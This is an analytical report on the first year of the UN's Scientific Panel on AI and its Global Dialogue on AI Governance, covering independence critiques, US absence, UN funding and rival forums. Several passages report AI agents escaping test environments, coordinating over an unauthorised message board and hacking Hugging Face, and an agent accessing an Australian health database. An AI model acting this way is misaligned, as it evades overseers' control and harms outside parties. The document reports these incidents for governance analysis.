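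Governments did not settle how the Panel should work. Comparing it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), its supposed model, shows how much they left open.

| | IPCC | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states decides them | The Panel has to write its own |
| Choice of questions | Governments help to define them | The Panel chooses within its mandate |
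| Drafts | Governments review them | No government review required |
| Final text | Governments approve the summary line by line | No approval by governments or the UN |
| Time per assessment | Six to seven years | One year; about four months for the first report |
| Members' interests | Confidential disclosure, which a standing committee reviews | Compulsory disclosure, but no published declarations in the July report |

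An IPCC-style cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI, because the systems under review would be obsolete by the time the report appeared. A faster process involves less checking, however. Line-by-line approval also makes it harder for governments to disown a report, though it doesn't guarantee their support, as the US departure from the IPCC shows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise, in which an advisory council would review the annual report without taking over the drafting. The founding resolution includes no such arrangement.

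Company ties have drawn more criticism than government ones. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. Some of those firms face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research, so Oweke doubts that the Panel can protect its work from industry influence. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN’s AI panel* identified Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft as two of the four. Barral is French and Tadesse is Ethiopian, so neither counts towards the limit of two American members. The limit on affiliations would stop one company from taking more than two seats, but several American companies could still have one or two each.

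There is a case for including them, because companies build almost all the leading models and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how the models work. Four members also cannot outvote the other 36. But they could soften a passage if the Panel publishes only what everyone can accept, and Ressa's description of the report suggests the Panel works roughly this way.

The most detailed critique came a week after the report, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that outsiders had no means of checking the Panel's independence. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so the critique did not come from an opponent of the idea.

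One concern was the Panel's funding. The founding resolution gave the Panel no budget of its own, and the secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The secretariat did not say how much each donor gave or whether conditions were attached. Tucker and colleagues proposed pooling contributions so that no donor's money would pay for any particular project. They also proposed published declarations of interest and a committee that could exclude members from topics where they had a conflict.

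They also objected that the Panel had smoothed over its disagreements, although its task includes recording them. The report states only that the Panel's members broadly agree and that none has to endorse every point. The criticism is fair, because a reader cannot tell which passages the members argued about. The Panel does list questions that research cannot answer, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, but these are gaps in the research rather than disputes between members. The United Kingdom had asked in February for published procedures on recording disagreements.

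Their objection about evidence is only partly convincing. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own systems, then relies on figures from developers or people close to them. That is a fair criticism of some figures, such as the Panel's repeated claim that developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code, which outsiders cannot easily verify. But the study on the length of software tasks came from METR, an evaluation group that does not build models. The Panel also cannot run its own tests, so the most it could do is explain how much weight it gives to each source. Gill did not help the Panel's case by saying in its press release (2026) that the report had put "independently verified" realities on the record, since summarising a study does not verify it.

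Tucker and colleagues also complained that the Panel paid more attention to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which some prominent members research, than to the everyday harms of existing systems. Two of the seven domains deal largely with human rights, culture and children, so the neglect of everyday harms is not severe. The Panel also drew on members' own research outside catastrophic risk. The estimate about 1,000 languages, for example, comes from a paper that Panel member Anna Korhonen co-wrote. Experts on any such panel will cite their own work, so the more serious weakness is that the Panel called its topics "some of the most pressing ones" without explaining how it picked them.

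*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) found a similar problem in the Panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio noted that the Panel contradicts this elsewhere by blaming harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

The dispute resumed in the autumn. On 25 September, Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026).

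The Panel does not appear to have replied directly to Tucker and colleagues. It says more generally that members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose their interests, and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. It also says that its secretariat does not direct the science and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. These safeguards deal fairly well with the fear that governments or UN officials might rewrite a report. They do much less to address concerns about company ties and donors, because the public cannot see the disclosures and a member can have a financial interest without receiving instructions from anyone.

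### The Dialogue in Geneva

Bengio and Ressa's Panel presented its report on 6 July 2026, the first day of the Dialogue in Geneva. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the two-day meeting. They had grouped the resolution's seven themes into four clusters, which put safety, for instance, in the same discussion as the compatibility of different countries' rules.

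The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening, gives the number as 1,600. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments represent countries with little computing power and few AI specialists, and their most immediate worry is missing the benefits of AI.

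CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Co-Chairs' summary counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count, turnout was high for a first meeting. But attendance does not show support, since even the United States sent a delegation.

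López and Tammsaar recorded four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
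- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Capacity-building is part of the first point and all of the second. None of the four points mentions testing advanced models, reporting incidents or keeping control of AI agents, although the Panel had just warned governments about all of these. The common ground is therefore much closer to governments' top priority than to that of most other groups. It is also so general that a government could agree with all four points without changing any policy, and even the US government could accept much of the first.

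The Dialogue produced no negotiated text or binding commitment. Before the meeting, López had spoken of aiming for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, but the founding resolution required only a summary from the Co-Chairs, which they delivered. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still saw the meeting as a rare opportunity when other forums for international cooperation are shrinking. That view is reasonable for a first session, but it will be harder to defend if the second also produces only a summary.

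### Preparations for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its Co-Chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their job is harder than López and Tammsaar's because they must also lead the consultations on common understandings. They have less than seven months between their appointment and the meeting, and the four points from Geneva contain little on safety that they can build on.

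The Panel has to finish its first full annual report in time for the same meeting. It has promised to take the results of the Geneva Dialogue into account and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which could give governments some of the influence over its agenda that developing countries had sought. Governments should then have both the report and the outcome of the consultations for the 2027 review.

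## Can the UN bodies make up for missing US support?

The Panel can replace some of what the US has withdrawn, because scientists can summarise research without the US government's help. The Dialogue has brought most governments together, but they have not yet agreed on anything specific. Neither body has much influence over the companies that build the most advanced AI.

### Shared evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argued in its July report that a scientific mandate should make its findings "resilient to political cycles". Its first year supports this claim. Despite US opposition, the Panel published a report and two briefs, with two Americans among the authors and donations from other governments. According to the United Nations, the members' terms run until 11 February 2029, three weeks after President Trump's term ends. Unless the General Assembly uses the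 2027 review to stop the Panel, it should outlast the administration that voted against it.

The Panel's September brief is the best example of useful work done without US support. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief gave governments an international body's account of the incident within about two months.

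But the Panel could study this incident only because it had become public. The Panel acknowledges in its July report that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Outside researchers may need access to a closed model's internal workings to check it for hidden dangerous behaviour, and only the developer can give them that access.

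The US government has better access to AI models than the UN does. Tanner and colleagues report that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. A friendlier administration could share some of the results with the Panel. Without them, the Panel has to rely on what companies publish and what other authorities make them disclose. California already requires some public reporting on AI risks. The European Union (EU) will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it has postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months.

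The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows how a scientific body can cope without the US government. The White House ordered the US to withdraw from the IPCC in January 2026, but much of the disruption came a year earlier. In February 2025 the administration kept its delegates away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA cancelled the contract for staff who supported one of the three working groups. The IPCC still had American authors, because universities and the American Geophysical Union nominated scientists when the government did not. It chose its authors in August 2025, five months before the withdrawal order.

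The IPCC, which depends on voluntary contributions, had also lost US money before. European governments paid more after the first Trump administration stopped contributing in 2017. The January 2026 order therefore mostly made an existing absence official. The main reports of the current cycle are still to come, so it is too early to tell whether the science has suffered.

This is only partly encouraging for the AI Panel. Climate scientists in many countries measure temperatures, ice and sea levels and publish the results, so the IPCC can still assess the climate without US delegates, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure what an unreleased OpenAI model does. The IPCC also had more than three decades of reports and settled procedures when the United States left, while the AI Panel had not yet met when the United States voted against it.

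### Agreement among states

The vote on the Panel's members in February 2026 is the only recorded measure of support for the UN's AI bodies. The 117 states in favour make up 61% of the UN's 193 members and 97% of the 121 that voted, but neither percentage is a good measure of support.

Using the lower figure means treating the 72 states that cast no vote as if they had doubts. Delegations miss votes for many reasons, and they had little reason to attend one that the United States was certain to lose. Some may have been unable to vote, since a state that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get back under that limit. The Co-Chairs of the Dialogue later counted delegations from 163 countries in Geneva, so roughly 40 of the states that cast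 no vote in February must have attended in July.

The higher figure overstates agreement, because the General Assembly was voting only on whether to appoint 40 named people to the Panel. A government could vote yes without accepting any limit on its companies, its own use of AI or its freedom to reject what the Panel writes. Even if the resolution had contained rules, they would not have been binding, because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

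States also had different reasons for voting yes. The EU and its partners, including close US allies such as Canada and South Korea, stressed scientific excellence and independence. The Group of 77 and China wanted "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly. These aims could easily conflict once governments start to draft a text.

Soon after the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande argued in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* that US rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", because governing AI is difficult without the country that leads in it. A change in the US position would not settle the older dispute between richer and developing countries over how much say governments should have in the Panel's work.

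The optimistic case depends on the UN bodies setting more modest goals. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) backs a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect existing efforts by smaller groups of countries. At the Geneva meeting, Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This would mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A developer in a small country could then prepare one set of documents for several regulators instead of paying for a new certification in each market.

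None of this needs US consent, and it would be worth having even if the United States ignored it. But Chatham House accepts that the approach cannot bind the United States or China. Caroli and Mande are therefore right about rules for the most advanced models, while Chatham House has the better argument about technical cooperation among other countries.

### Restraint on developers

Restraint is much harder to achieve without the United States, because most AI computing power is there. The Panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, while China had 15% and all other countries 10%. American institutions also produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 elsewhere. The computing figures cover only known clusters and are a year old, but only a very large error would erase the US lead.

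Location matters because someone has to enforce the rules. The US government can inspect a data centre in Texas, demand a company's records, fine it or prosecute its managers, but the UN can do none of this. If every country except the US agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, the limit would still not cover the three quarters of that computing power located in the US.

Other countries have some leverage. The Panel noted that at some steps in making AI chips, a single company supplies at least 80% of the world market. Two such companies are ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips. Their governments could in theory make sales conditional on safety, but the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles. Taiwan is also not a UN member, so the Dialogue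 would be an odd place to organise such a policy.

Governments can also regulate what companies sell in their markets or do to their citizens. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Such an incident gives a foreign government a reason to act under its own law, whatever the US position on global governance. The Panel and the Dialogue could help governments compare such cases, but any penalty would come from a national authority or the EU.

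### What the companies asked for

On the day of the Australian disclosure, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. Altman told governments that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*). He and Amodei wanted countries to set safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, Co-Chair of the Panel, also briefed the Council.

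Just before the White House refused new global governance at a UN meeting on frontier AI, the heads of two leading US companies had asked for part of it. This is the strongest evidence that the UN can do something about American developers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists most of the speakers' proposals, some of which could begin without the US government.

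| Proposal | Who made it | Could it start without Washington? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reporting of AI incidents | Altman, Amodei and Bengio | Yes, if companies volunteer the information |
| Common standards for testing models | Altman and Amodei | Yes, but companies could ignore them |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Partly; he wanted every country to agree |
| Ways for states to verify what models can do and whether others keep their promises | Amodei | Not for models kept in the United States |
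| Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did | Delangue | Only where another government can require it |
| Licences for the most advanced AI | Bengio | Not for development in the United States |

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bengio's licensing proposal. The request was awkward because he had declined in July to make recommendations on the Panel's behalf. He is free to hold his own view, but listeners may not separate it from the Panel he co-chairs.

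The companies' requests also warrant caution. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, Roytburg reports, but that leaves the decision with OpenAI. Roytburg also points out that a few rich companies would find it easiest to meet extensive testing and verification requirements. Delangue, whose company was attacked in July, wanted more open models instead. He said safeguards on closed American models had blocked his staff from using them against the attack, so they turned to an open Chinese one.

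OpenAI and Anthropic could test their own proposal now, because US opposition to the UN bodies does not by itself stop a company from promptly publishing incident reports in a common format. The Panel could then analyse the reports. This would give governments better evidence and perhaps embarrass a careless developer, but it would not restrain a company that chose to stop reporting.

The Security Council has more power than the General Assembly, since it can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto them. The September meeting was a briefing, and the US response gave little sign that a binding decision would follow.

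### The UN's shortage of cash

Money is a problem for the Panel and the Dialogue mainly because both depend on UN staff, whom the organisation has struggled to pay. The bodies themselves are cheap by UN standards, and the Panel has already found donors.

*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the General Assembly set the UN's regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before, and that the organisation abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January. Even the smaller budget exceeded the cash coming in. The United Nations reported that states still owed about $2.8 billion to the regular budget at the end of April. In May the UN's head of management warned that the cash would last only until mid-August.

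In September the United States then paid part of its debt, transferring $725 million for the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). PTI put the remaining US debt at more than $4 billion, but much of that is for peacekeeping and has little to do with AI. For the regular budget, an Indian delegate said in October that all states still owed a total of $1.46 billion and that one country owed over 90% of it, or about $1.3 billion. The UN had put US arrears to the regular budget at $2.04 billion in May, and subtracting the September payment leaves almost the same amount. Washington says its total debt is much lower than the UN claims.

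The payment helped the UN only temporarily. Ronny Patz, an expert on UN finance, said in August that a large payment would get the UN through the year, though with "zero reserves", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. In July the General Assembly had also changed a rule that made the UN credit states for unspent money even when it had never received that money, Onmanorama (2026) reported. The change removes one cause of the UN's cash shortage but does not make states pay on time.

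The United States may also lose influence because of its arrears. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, expected it to lose its General Assembly vote in January 2027 unless it paid more, although grace periods are possible. It would keep its Security Council veto, but the General Assembly will hold the 2027 review. The United States, the most prominent opponent of the Panel and the Dialogue, might therefore be unable to vote in that review.

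### Does US absence help China?

China has presented itself as the defender of the UN's role. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 treated the UN as the main place for governing AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Caroli and Mande think China wants to weaken US leadership in AI and win goodwill among developing countries. They argue that the US refusal reinforces a leadership vacuum that China seems ready to fill.

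American officials object that authoritarian governments may sway the Panel and the Dialogue, but by staying away they remove one of the countries best able to resist. This is awkward for the White House, whose own AI plan promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Officials answer that the way to limit that influence is to keep such bodies weak and spread American technology. That could work for standards, which often follow the products people use. It does less to influence the wording of UN texts, which other governments can negotiate without the United States.

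So far, though, China has not filled the gap left by the United States. It has no more seats on the Panel than the United States, and none of the four co-chairs appointed for the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues represents China. European governments and Japan have paid for the Panel's work, but China was not among the 129 states that had paid their UN dues in full by 18 August.

China is also building a rival to the UN process that it claims to support. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a way to share AI with countries that would otherwise depend on a few American companies. Experts at a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the new body had no Western and few African participants, and called it more of an optics exercise than a source of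 clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

The membership could grow, and its 29 signatories outnumbered the 24 that Pax Silica had at the time. But a government that wants cheap Chinese models does not have to support Chinese wording at the UN. The vacuum argument therefore works better as a warning about the next negotiation than as a description of the first year.

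### Other ways to bring allies together

Britain plans to try another route when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards for safe development, Borenstein and Peltz report.

The G20 has some advantages over the Dialogue. It includes the United States, China and the EU, and a group of about 20 can negotiate faster than 193 states. US allies could also support the plan without joining a UN process that Washington has denounced. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the text or remove anything demanding from it. Most developing countries would again have no seat of their own, which was the complaint that led to the UN bodies.

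The UN could still be useful even if countries make the main decisions elsewhere. One speaker at the July meeting compared its role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions instead of writing new rules. The Panel could supply the evidence for a G20 text, for example, and the Dialogue could let countries outside the G20 comment on it. This role suits the bodies' actual powers, but it is modest because the UN can't do much coordinating if the US, the most important country involved, refuses to follow.

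Participants at the same meeting agreed that US engagement would improve the chances of progress in any international forum. This is hard to dispute, but how much it would help depends on what the US does. Sending a delegation to Geneva in July, for example, did not commit it to anything. US engagement would help much more if the country shared test results or incident reports, or was willing to put agreed standards into US law.
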